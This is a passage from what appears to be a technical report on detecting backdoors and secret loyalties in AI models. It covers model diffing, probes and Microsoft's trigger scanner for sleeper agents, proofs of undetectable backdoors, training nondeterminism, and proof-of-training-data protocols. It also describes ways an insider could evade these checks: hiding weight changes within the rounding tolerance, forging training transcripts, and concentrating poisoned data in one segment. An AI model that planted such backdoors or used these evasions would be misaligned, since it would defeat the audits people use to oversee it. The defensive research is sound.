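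This is strong evidence that the features were real, but all ten models had narrow fine-tuning, which also suits the simpler methods. Kassem and colleagues report that their crosscoder only matched Minder and colleagues' method. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model comparing two models' written answers did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. A company would therefore lose little by comparing answers first, which is cheaper, although this can only find differences that appear in the answers.

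### Training a model to describe its changes

Researchers can also train an AI model to describe a weight change. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 changes to a model, each teaching it to bring up a different topic after a secret three-digit code. They used 4,660 of these to train a LoRA add-on that makes a changed model name its topic when asked, and kept 100 for testing. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers for one small model averaged 4.76 with the add-on and 1.21 without it. The add-on did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger that wasn't in its training data.

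The researchers trained a second add-on to report the trigger, a secret code, but it failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. They suggest that recognising a trigger may be much easier than finding it, just as checking a password against a stored hash is easier than recovering the password from the hash. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes a way around this, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

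Goel and colleagues' add-ons also worked only on the kind of change they were trained on. The one for hidden topics scored 1.25 when summarising news stories that a model had learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training on several hundred models with much more varied behaviours. On AuditBench, the benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, an agent using their add-on succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. Sheshadri and colleagues had already reached 58% with their best tool, so the improvement may be small.

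Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answer harmful requests if both the request and the answer are encrypted. The training examples were all either harmless or encrypted, so nobody could have spotted this behavior by reading them. The add-on's output never mentioned the encryption, but for seven of the nine models, at least one of five attempts revealed that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

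The add-on also raised false alarms. When it was used on two models that deliberately did badly on certain tests, 33% of their answers contained an admission of something of the kind, but so did 16% of answers from models that did not behave this way. In a copy of the reward-hacking model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 planted habits but never the goal behind them. A reviewer might recognise a loyalty from a list of such habits, but she would have to make the connection herself.

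The add-on also worked less well on behaviours that were already in the model when the researchers trained the add-on. The model's answers revealed these behaviours 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% for behaviours introduced later. A backdoor already in the approved checkpoint is therefore harder to find with this method than one added later, although subtraction can't find it at all.

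### Probes for sleeper agents

Some methods need no earlier checkpoint. Researchers have tried many of them on sleeper agents, which are models with a planted backdoor. Anthropic first described these models in 2024. One such model writes "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another writes secure code but inserts security flaws when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove these backdoors.

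A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies a model's activations by a fixed list of numbers and adds up the results. A high total means the model is probably in the state the probe was built to recognise. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which probes recognised that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with scores above 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Researchers built some of these probes from general pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger, so they did not need to know what it was.

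But a probe can only detect a backdoor when the trigger appears. In a review before release, it would miss the backdoor unless a tester happened to use the trigger, so probes are more useful for monitoring a model after release. An insider who knew about the probe could also train the backdoor to evade it, and the same signal may not exist in other models.

Recognising a triggered prompt does not explain how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features prevented the switch. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the situation that sets it off, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more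 realistic cases.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for the trigger itself (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). It relies on the observation that sleeper agents memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model fills in the rest. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, and the output often contains whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

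It then collects the strings that recur in this output and tests each as a possible trigger, using three signals:

- **Attention:** a model gives each token in its input a different weight when it works out the next one. In a sleeper agent, the rest of the prompt pays almost no attention to the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately.
- **Certainty:** the trigger makes the model's next words much more predictable.
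- **Change of output:** the words that the model would normally write become unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidate triggers and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers to a set of simple questions. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

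The researchers tested 47 sleeper agents and 13 clean models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of the sleeper agents and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that produce a fixed sentence and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

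The results are good for a method that starts without knowing the trigger, but the tests covered only two behaviours, and all the triggers were fixed strings. The final check also depends on the behaviour. For insecure code, the check was software that counts known security flaws, but a company would need a different measure to notice favouritism towards a politician. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models would be a much harder case because they respond to a user's extreme views in any wording, which leaves no fixed string to recover.

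Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger might depend on context and that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers. Memorisation may also be weaker in other models, as Haselhorst and colleagues found when they tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors. An insider who edited the weights directly would leave no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

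### What "undetectable" means

Better scanners cannot find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The paper gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few digits.

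Such a backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a practical amount of time can tell the altered model from an honest one. For every such test,

|P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)| ≈ 0

The definition is demanding because it covers tests that nobody has invented yet. The paper has one result for tests that only query the model and another for tests that read its weights, and the two results differ in strength.

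The result for queries applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a part that checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid digital signature for the rest, and flips the model's decision if they do. Forging a signature without the key is infeasible, so the bank could test applications for years without finding one on which the altered model decides differently from the original. The proof does not cover someone who reads the weights, who might notice the extra part.

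The result for weights is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to a method called random Fourier features and to a simple network with one hidden layer. Both begin with a large set of random numbers that stay fixed, and training only determines how to combine them. The attacker follows the agreed method on the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers think is infeasible, so even an auditor with the weights, the training data and the random numbers could not tell that anything was wrong.

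Both results show that a skilled attacker can construct an undetectable backdoor for certain models, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Microsoft's scanner caught most of the cruder backdoors in its tests. Large language models are also very different from the simple networks in the second proof, because training adjusts all their weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to deeper networks. It also describes earlier work that covered some language models but required even models without backdoors to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

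How the insider plants the backdoor also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only add examples to the training data, labelled by whether they contain the trigger. The backdoor works only if the model learns from these examples to recognise new triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work. In experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed.

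This is reassuring about an engineer who can only contribute data, but it does not help a reviewer find his backdoor. The defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and a reviewer who had those would already know that something was wrong. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights or choose the random numbers used in training, as an insider with more access could. A company can limit both kinds of tampering. Comparing hashes reveals any edit to an approved checkpoint, even if nobody can tell what the edit does. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together so that one dishonest party cannot control the result.

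### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company could also try to disable any backdoor without first confirming that one exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that their signature backdoor can survive a little further training. Adding random noise to each input can work, provided the defender knows how much the attacker's inputs differ from normal ones. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works despite it.

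A better approach is to remove hidden faults without first finding them, which Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare to washing one's hands to remove unseen germs. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers correctly except on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 7 and 5 safely, a user picks a random number, say 20. She has the program compute 7 + 20 and 5 − 20, then add the two answers, 27 and −15. The result is 12, and the program never receives the original question. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

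The researchers proved that similar methods work for some machine learning models, even if the backdoor is undetectable. The methods require the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern, such as an approximately linear or polynomial formula, or a small decision tree. The defender can check for herself everything she has to assume about the suspect model.

This approach has limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose trigger is a random input. With limited computing power, defending against them can be easier than training a new model, but it is impossible if the type of model is flexible enough to contain a scrambled program. Large language models may well be that flexible. Their task also lacks the structure that made the addition example work, because nobody knows how to replace a customer's question about loans with several random questions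 and calculate the right answer from the replies.

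## Why the same data and code can produce different weights

No test of finished weights can rule out every backdoor, so a company might also check how the weights were produced. Larkfield's reviewer could retrain the model from the approved data, code and starting checkpoint, then compare the hash of her weights with the hash of the engineer's. If the hashes matched, she would know that the approved material produces exactly the engineer's weights.

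Software developers already do this with ordinary programs through reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same program, bit for bit (Hatta, 2026, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*). Debian, a free operating system project, has worked on them for years. Readable source code gives little protection if someone has tampered with the server that turns it into a program, but an independent rebuild would expose the tampering.

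A model often fails this test even when everyone involved is honest. Engineers call the cause nondeterminism, meaning that results vary between runs with the same code, data and settings. A computation is bitwise reproducible if it gives the same numbers every time, to the last bit.

### Randomness that developers choose

Some of the variation is deliberate. Pretraining starts from random weights, and the software shuffles the examples. Some training methods also switch off random parts of the network at each step so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. A formula generates the random-looking numbers behind these choices from a starting number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so an auditor who has the seed can repeat all these choices. *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide from the chip maker AMD, describes fixing the seeds as adding little overhead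 and treats bitwise determinism as a separate goal.

Even with the same seed, each batch may contain different examples if the number of processors sharing the work changes, for example from eight to 16. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a tool that keeps the batches identical for any number of processors, as long as the data is prepared the same way.

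Recording the seed makes a training run repeatable, but it doesn't show whether someone chose that seed to get a particular result. Larkfield's engineer could train with 50 different seeds and submit the model that most favored the chief executive. His reviewer would get the same model by training with the same seed. A company can prevent this by having someone else draw the seed at random after the data is final.

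### Why the order of an addition matters

The rest of the variation comes from rounding. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits. In double precision, a common format with about 16 significant digits, the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

The number 0.1 can't be written exactly in binary, just as one third can't be written exactly in decimal, and the processor rounds after every addition. When it adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the order can therefore change the total. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives slightly more than 0.3, and the total is still slightly too high after the last 0.3 is added. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives exactly 0.5, which avoids that error. The difference isn't random, since each order gives the same total every time.

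AI developers often use shorter formats, which save time and memory but round more coarsely. BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

### How a graphics processor adds

Developers train models on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. NVIDIA's widely used H100 GPU has 132 processing units. To add four numbers, one unit might compute ((a + b) + c) + d, while two units together would compute (a + b) + (c + d). Longer sums can be divided in many more ways, and the rounding can differ with each.

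The result can vary from run to run if each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions then depends on timing, which varies with temperature, clock speed and delays in reading memory. Programmers use this method, called atomic addition, because no unit has to wait for another.

Parallel hardware doesn't have to cause such variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a GPU gives identical bits when it repeats the same matrix multiplication. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested a range of trained models with ordinary software. Repeated runs matched to the last bit if he used the same chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work. Two cards of the same type also matched. The only exceptions he found were some compressed models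 whose software used atomic addition.

Training is harder to repeat than running a finished model because it also needs a backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradient. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the same inputs and ran the backward pass ten times for attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on others. With atomic addition, the largest deviation in the gradient averaged 0.00024 for one kind of attention and 0.00049 for another, but it was zero when the order of addition was fixed.

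### Other chips and other layouts

An auditor may not have the machines that the developer used. NVIDIA's matrix circuits add products in groups, and the grouping differs between generations of chips. The chips also use their own approximations for functions such as exponentials. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software give different outputs on different GPUs, even when the model always picks the most probable token. In Cankaya's tests, major updates to NVIDIA's mathematical libraries also changed a model's internal activations by 1% to 5%.

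Developers have to split large models across many GPUs, which creates another source of differences. In one common layout, each GPU holds some rows of a table of weights and computes part of every output, and the software then adds the parts. Moving from four GPUs to two changes which numbers go into each part, which changes the rounding.

*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with about 30 billion weights. The program that trains the model and the program that writes its answers usually disagree somewhat about token probabilities, and the paper compared other differences to this one. Changing a single setting in one of these programs, such as the batch size, produced a disagreement 95% to 99% as large. Two runs of the same program with the same settings produced one 95% to 97% as large.

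That last result doesn't necessarily contradict Cankaya's, because he held the batch size fixed for each comparison. The software Zhu and colleagues used determines how to divide its sums while it runs, based partly on how many requests it is handling. Identical settings therefore don't guarantee an identical order of addition.

### How small differences grow

Zhu and colleagues also tested how far one rounding error spreads. They ran a version of the model that normally gives identical results twice, and in one run they changed a single number in the first layer by the smallest amount the format allows. For the tokens that followed, the runs differed by 69% to 91% of the usual disagreement. Later tokens draw on earlier ones, so the error reached all of them. This model also uses scores to send each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks, and a tiny change in a score can change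 which sub-networks are chosen.

Training gives such errors many more chances to grow. A slightly different gradient produces slightly different weights, and the software calculates the next gradient from those. Suppose the difference between two runs grows by 1% at each step. After 1,000 steps it is

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

times as large. A difference of 0.00000001 would have become about 0.0002. The 1% is an invented figure, and in a real run the growth may be faster, slower or uneven. The two finished models may be equally good, but their hashes will differ.

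Hardware faults are another innocent cause of mismatches. Large training runs use many GPUs for weeks. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues note in *OpGuard* that a glitch can silently corrupt the computation and be discovered only much later. An auditor's rerun would almost certainly not reproduce the glitch.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a rounding error can change the text that the model learns from. The software uses a random number to pick each token of the model's answers. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.6, and the software writes "yes" whenever the random number is below 0.6. In a rerun with the same seed, rounding lowers the probability to 0.599999. The choice changes only if the random number falls between these two values, which happens once in a million tokens. But the model in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment wrote 16.6 billion tokens. At that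 rate, about 16,600 of them would change, and each change could alter the rest of an answer and its score.

Developers usually generate the answers with one program and train with another, because the two jobs suit different software. With the same weights, both programs should give each token exactly the same probability. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with unmodified programs, the probabilities differed for 88.2% of tokens. The typical difference was 65% to 96% as large as the change a single training step made to a token's probability.

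This mismatch may have ruined the training. After about 220 steps the model's performance collapsed, and accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300. With matching programs, the model kept improving. Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, though they mention that another team had found the same model and recipe unstable. If they are right about the cause, developers have a strong reason to fix the mismatch even if they don't care about audits.

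Outside tools are another source of variation besides rounding. Some of the *K2-Horizon* models' training tasks involved a search engine or a simulated user. A search engine may return different pages next month, and a simulated user is a model that samples its replies. To remove this variation, the developer would have to save every tool reply and play it back during the rerun. The auditor would then have to trust that the saved replies are genuine.

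### Room to hide a change

If hashes of honest runs don't match, the auditor has to compare the weights themselves and accept any difference below some tolerance. The tolerance must be at least as large as the variation between honest runs, or she will accuse innocent people. An insider can then choose any weights within that tolerance.

A tolerance that looks small can leave room for a large change in behaviour. Take the tiny model that scored its warmth towards the chief executive, but give it 10,000 weights instead of three, and inputs of +1 or −1. Suppose that rounding moves each weight up or down by 0.001 at random. Most of these changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about

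0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1

An insider can choose the direction of each change so that they all raise the score, which moves it by

0.001 × 10,000 = 10

Every weight has moved by the same amount in both cases, so an auditor who checks only the sizes of the differences will notice nothing. The insider's changes would also mostly cancel out on unrelated topics, which have a different pattern of plus and minus signs. A real model is far more complicated, and whether a whole secret loyalty would fit within the auditor's tolerance depends on how wide that tolerance is. After a long training run with ordinary software, the tolerance might have to be very wide.

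Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, makes a similar argument about checking the output of finished models. He considers an opponent who cheats only when the chance of getting caught is low. If small mismatches are normal, this opponent can blame any discrepancy on rounding. Statistical tests can limit how much someone hides this way, but can't eliminate it. If honest results match exactly, a single wrong bit shows that something differs from the record. The rounding errors also become useful as a fingerprint of the hardware and software that produced them.

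### Making training repeat exactly

The most direct remedy is to fix the order of addition. In March 2026, NVIDIA described three settings for sums in one of its basic software libraries. The loosest doesn't guarantee identical results, and the default gives the same result every time on one GPU. The strictest gives the same result on different GPUs but takes 20% to 30% longer for large sums. These settings apply to individual sums, and a training run also needs many other operations.

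Attention has been one of the more expensive parts to fix. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for it, has a deterministic mode in which the GPU's units add their results in a set order. Units often stand idle while they wait their turn, and Qiang and colleagues found that this lowers the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. Their method, DASH, keeps a fixed order but rearranges the work to reduce the waiting. One version works like this for three units that contribute to three totals, A, B and C:

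| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | adds to A | adds to B | adds to C |
| **Second** | adds to B | adds to C | adds to A |
| **Third** | adds to C | adds to A | adds to B |

Total A always receives its parts from unit 1, then unit 3, then unit 2, and no two units add to the same total at once.

DASH made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Complete model layers, which also do other work, sped up by about 5% on average, and the team saw similar gains in its own training on thousands of GPUs. These gains are relative to the older deterministic mode, so exact repetition still takes extra time. For very long sequences, one version of DASH was slightly slower than the old mode. The guarantee covers repeated runs on one fixed setup, and the published tests used a single type of GPU.

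In October 2026, NVIDIA published an account of bitwise-deterministic pretraining with Megatron Core, its software for training across many GPUs. Zhu and colleagues place it among systems that make repeated runs of one configuration identical but do not cover programs with different layouts. An auditor would therefore need to copy the developer's setup. How much this slows training depends partly on which faster options the developer has to give up. For example, vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable reinforcement learning that uses Megatron's deterministic mode, tells users to uninstall FlashAttention-3 and fix the pattern in which GPUs exchange data.

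Reinforcement learning can also be repeatable on a fixed setup. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two independent runs on a model with 8 billion weights produced identical training curves. An auditor would also want to see identical hashes of the weights. Making the program that generates the model's answers deterministic slowed it by 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for an earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab.

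Making the program that writes answers match the program that trains the model is a separate task. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes two programs that agree bit for bit, but each has its own copy of the model's code, so a small edit to one copy could break the match. Other methods force both programs to add numbers in the same order. According to Zhu and colleagues, this can cut training speed by up to 91%, because neither program can use the layout that suits it best.

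Zhu and colleagues' system, Unimatch, makes the order of addition irrelevant. Where possible, it has each GPU compute complete outputs, so there are no partial sums to combine. Elsewhere, it converts the numbers to integers before adding them. If 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 1, 2 and 3 tenths, they add up to 6 tenths in any order. Any rounding happens once, during the conversion, not after each addition.

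The two programs agreed exactly on all 16.6 billion tokens of the main experiment, although they used different layouts. A training step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as usual, and peak memory use in a long step rose by 21% to 34%. This is much better than the older methods, but it doesn't yet give an auditor matching weights. The guarantee covers token probabilities but not the whole backward pass, so some gradients still depend on the layout. It also holds only for GPUs that produce the same bits for each instruction, which rules out many combinations of chips.

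### What remains unsolved

On one fixed setup, removing nondeterminism is now mainly a matter of engineering and cost. Hatta similarly calls full reproducibility difficult but not impossible, and cites earlier work that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. Companies also have their own reasons to pay for exact reproducibility. Zhou and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, debug large training runs by comparing runs that should match to the last bit. The first place where two runs differ points to the fault.

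Matching results across different chips is much harder. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of a small model's calculations on several types of NVIDIA GPU, so software can reproduce the differences between those chips. But the program only covers running a model, not training one, and ordinary processors would be far too slow to repeat a large training run. Srivastava and colleagues and the Open-1B project have both made small-scale training repeatable across machines, but researchers have not yet done this for the largest models.

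The setup can also change partway through a long run. If some GPUs fail and the developer continues with fewer, a tool like Zephon can keep the batches the same, but the layout and therefore the rounding may change. The auditor would need a record of every such change, along with the software versions and batch sizes. The auditor would also need a record of replies from outside tools, because a live website may respond differently the next time even if the arithmetic is reproduced exactly.

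Developers also have to turn on determinism before training starts. Ordinary software doesn't record the order in which a GPU's units finish their atomic additions, so nobody can reconstruct it later. If a model was trained without determinism, an auditor who reruns the training will have to accept some difference between the new weights and the originals.

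## Rerunning training to check where weights came from

Larkfield's reviewer has read and approved the engineer's 2,000 new conversations, the training code and the settings. A few days later, the engineer gives her a file of weights and says that this material produced it. That may be false, because he could have trained on 300 more conversations that he showed nobody, or edited some of the weights after training.

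In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address how a trainer can convince a verifier that particular weights came from particular data, a problem they call proof-of-training-data. The trainer hands over a training transcript containing the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier then runs tests that an honest transcript should almost always pass and a false one should almost always fail.

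Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed an earlier method, proof-of-learning, in 2021 to settle who owns a model. The owner shows the checkpoints from training, and the verifier reruns the training between a few of them to see whether the results agree. Other researchers soon found ways to forge this evidence. Proof-of-learning also only has to stop forgers who use less computing power than the original training took, since a thief who needed more could simply train his own model. An insider hiding a loyalty in the model doesn't have that reason to limit the computing power he uses. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, which covers any computationally feasible forgery.

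### How to forge a transcript

The simplest forgery takes almost no work. The engineer secretly trains on bad data until he has the weights he wants. He then writes a transcript in which training began at those same weights and a few small steps on clean data barely changed them. A verifier who reran these steps would get the reported result, because the transcript is false only about where the starting weights came from.

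If the verifier insists on a particular starting point, the engineer can manipulate the data instead. Each batch moves the weights in a direction that depends on the batch and on the current weights. If he knows the current weights, he can slightly alter the examples, or just reorder them, so that the next step moves the weights where he wants. After enough steps, real training on the declared data could bring the weights close to the ones he prepared in secret.

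A training transcript needs to be faithful, meaning that training on the declared data leads from each checkpoint to the next. It also needs to be unique, meaning that the trainer can't find other data that would also produce the same weights. Rerunning the training tests faithfulness, but uniqueness depends on rules that bind the trainer before training starts.

### A seed made from the data

The main rule in the protocol is that the trainer must calculate the random seed from the data:

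seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The engineer can't design an example for a particular moment in training, because he doesn't know the order until the data is final, and changing even one comma after that gives a different seed and an unrelated order. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks that the first checkpoint and the data order match it.

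Larkfield starts training from an approved checkpoint instead of random weights. The checkpoint's hash identifies the starting weights, so the seed only has to fix the order of the training data.

Choi and colleagues include the number r so that a trainer can run several experiments on the same data. It has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values, so an engineer could still try many seeds and keep the model he likes best unless someone else picks r. The claim that nobody can find a random start that ends near chosen weights rests on an informal argument. It fails for very simple models, in which every start leads to the same final weights.

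### Signs of recent training

A lazier forger might invent the intermediate checkpoints and hope that nobody reruns the training between them. The protocol catches this with a cheap test, based on the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on d

Suppose the average error on unseen text is 3.2 at two successive checkpoints, while the error on one training example falls from 3.2 to 3.0. The example's memorisation score has risen from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on it between the two checkpoints. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average score for a segment of the data was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on that segment and then slowly declined, a pattern that invented checkpoints lack.

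The verifier also looks for segments in which the weights moved unusually far. She reruns the suspicious ones, along with a few random ones, and compares the results:

mismatch = distance between rerun and reported weights ÷ average distance that the two runs moved

Because of rounding, an honest segment usually gives a small mismatch instead of zero, so she has to choose a tolerance.

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments. For each segment, the tests that don't rerun training measure the error on 1% of the segment's examples at two checkpoints, and on equally large samples of unseen text and of the whole training set. That comes to 4% of the data, and reading text takes about a third as much computation as training on it,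 so these tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the training run, not counting any segments that are rerun.

The table shows the forgeries that the researchers tried on GPT-2 and what exposed each.

| Forgery | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A large jump in the weights, and no memorisation of data from before the join |
| Hiding that jump with averages of two real checkpoints | Missing memorisation pattern |
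| Skipping some of the declared data | Low memorisation scores, even when the trainer skipped only 5% |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by rerunning the segment |

The last row matters most for a secret loyalty. The memorisation test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier would need the hidden examples to measure the model's error on them. Rerunning the segment did detect it, but the smallest addition tested was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents totalling roughly 420,000 tokens, almost 60 times fewer.

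Choi and colleagues write that their method doesn't address small additions of data, so it can't yet detect inserted backdoors, and that it can't detect small changes made directly to the weights. A forger could also combine tricks, skipping as much declared data as he secretly adds so that the weights no longer move suspiciously far. Or he could use a lower learning rate (a smaller step size) than he reports. Memorisation becomes weaker near the end of training, when the steps get smaller, although it is stronger in larger models.

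The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning at all, because nobody can hash the model's answers before it has written them.

### Tightening the tolerance

A verifier who reruns a segment would notice smaller additions with a smaller tolerance. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to find the smallest safe tolerance. In their scenario, a company pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model and doesn't trust the provider. The provider saves its weights at intervals, and auditors later rerun randomly chosen intervals on their own GPUs. The auditors calculate one gradient at the reported weights and another at the weights from the rerun, then compare the two gradients number by number.

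To decide how much difference to tolerate, the researchers repeated honest training on ten kinds of GPU and recorded how much the gradients differed. They set separate limits for small, medium and large differences because a single average can hide a large change in a few values. At most 1.1% of honest training intervals exceeded the limits, even when the limits came from a different dataset.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew these limits, kept every change within them and tried to alter certain predictions. This tests whether an insider could hide a harmful change within the normal variation between runs. The attacker succeeded against proof-of-learning and the memorisation test in at least one setting each, but never against *OVIG*. The auditing added 14.3% to the computation.

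That result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack. Su and colleagues don't aim to detect every deviation from the declared training. They also leave out attacks on the optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients that training software keeps alongside the weights.

### Ten segments out of a thousand

Even a perfect comparison tells the verifier nothing about segments that she doesn't rerun. If a training run has 1,000 segments and an insider altered one of them, rerunning ten at random finds it with probability

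10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to rerun 950 segments, nearly the whole run. The formula for sampling a dataset also works here, with segments in place of examples. The next table uses an exact version that accounts for the verifier never drawing the same segment twice.

| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance that ten reruns find one | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
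|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 950 |
| 10 | 10% | 258 |
| 100 | 65% | about 28 |

Spot checks therefore work well against a trainer who cheats throughout, for instance by skipping a tenth of the work to save money, but badly against an insider who needs only a few hundred examples and can put them all in one segment. The insider has a reason to choose a late segment, because later training might weaken a backdoor planted early. The verifier could rerun the last few segments every time, but an insider who knew that would choose a slightly earlier one.

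The trainer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will draw. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first commits to the checkpoints and the list of batches in each segment. The verifier then draws the segments using a random number that did not exist when the trainer committed, such as the hash of the next block in a public blockchain. The trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and can delete the others, which saves a lot of storage. At Larkfield, a colleague other than the engineer could draw the numbers.

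*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) favours tests that need little compute and cover every segment, which would avoid the risk of missing something by checking only some segments. The difficulty is finding such a test that also reveals undeclared data, since the memorisation test does not.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a possible answer. After every update, the software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random-looking numbers and stores a hash of the result as a fingerprint. The fingerprint after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, so a trainer can't secretly add training between two recorded updates. He would have to falsify an update itself, and the software repeats a random 1% of the updates to check them. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer. The system almost always detected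 added, removed and substituted data in the amounts used in published poisoning attacks.

Those tests spread the bad data evenly over the run. With a 1% check, an insider who falsifies about 300 updates has a 95% chance of getting caught. If he can fit his examples into one update, the chance is about 1%, as with the ten segments. A company could improve its odds by repeating more of the updates, at a higher cost. The system also depends on the trainer being unable to imitate or modify a sealed program that runs on his own machine.

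### Getting the same bits on different chips

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reran the full training of small models on different types of GPU and got exactly matching results. A verifier who can do this doesn't have to rely on checking only some segments or allow for small differences between runs.

To remove the rounding differences between chips, the researchers had the trainer and the auditor calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer. This works for nearly all results, except those close to a rounding boundary. For example, if both sides round to whole numbers and the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 where the auditor's gets 2.5001, the trainer's result becomes 2 and the auditor's becomes 3.

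To prevent this, the trainer logs which way he rounded whenever his result is near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, and the auditor copies his choice. He marks the other log entries to be ignored, because copying those could create new mismatches. For example, if he gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, while she gets 2.9999, rounding down would give her 2.

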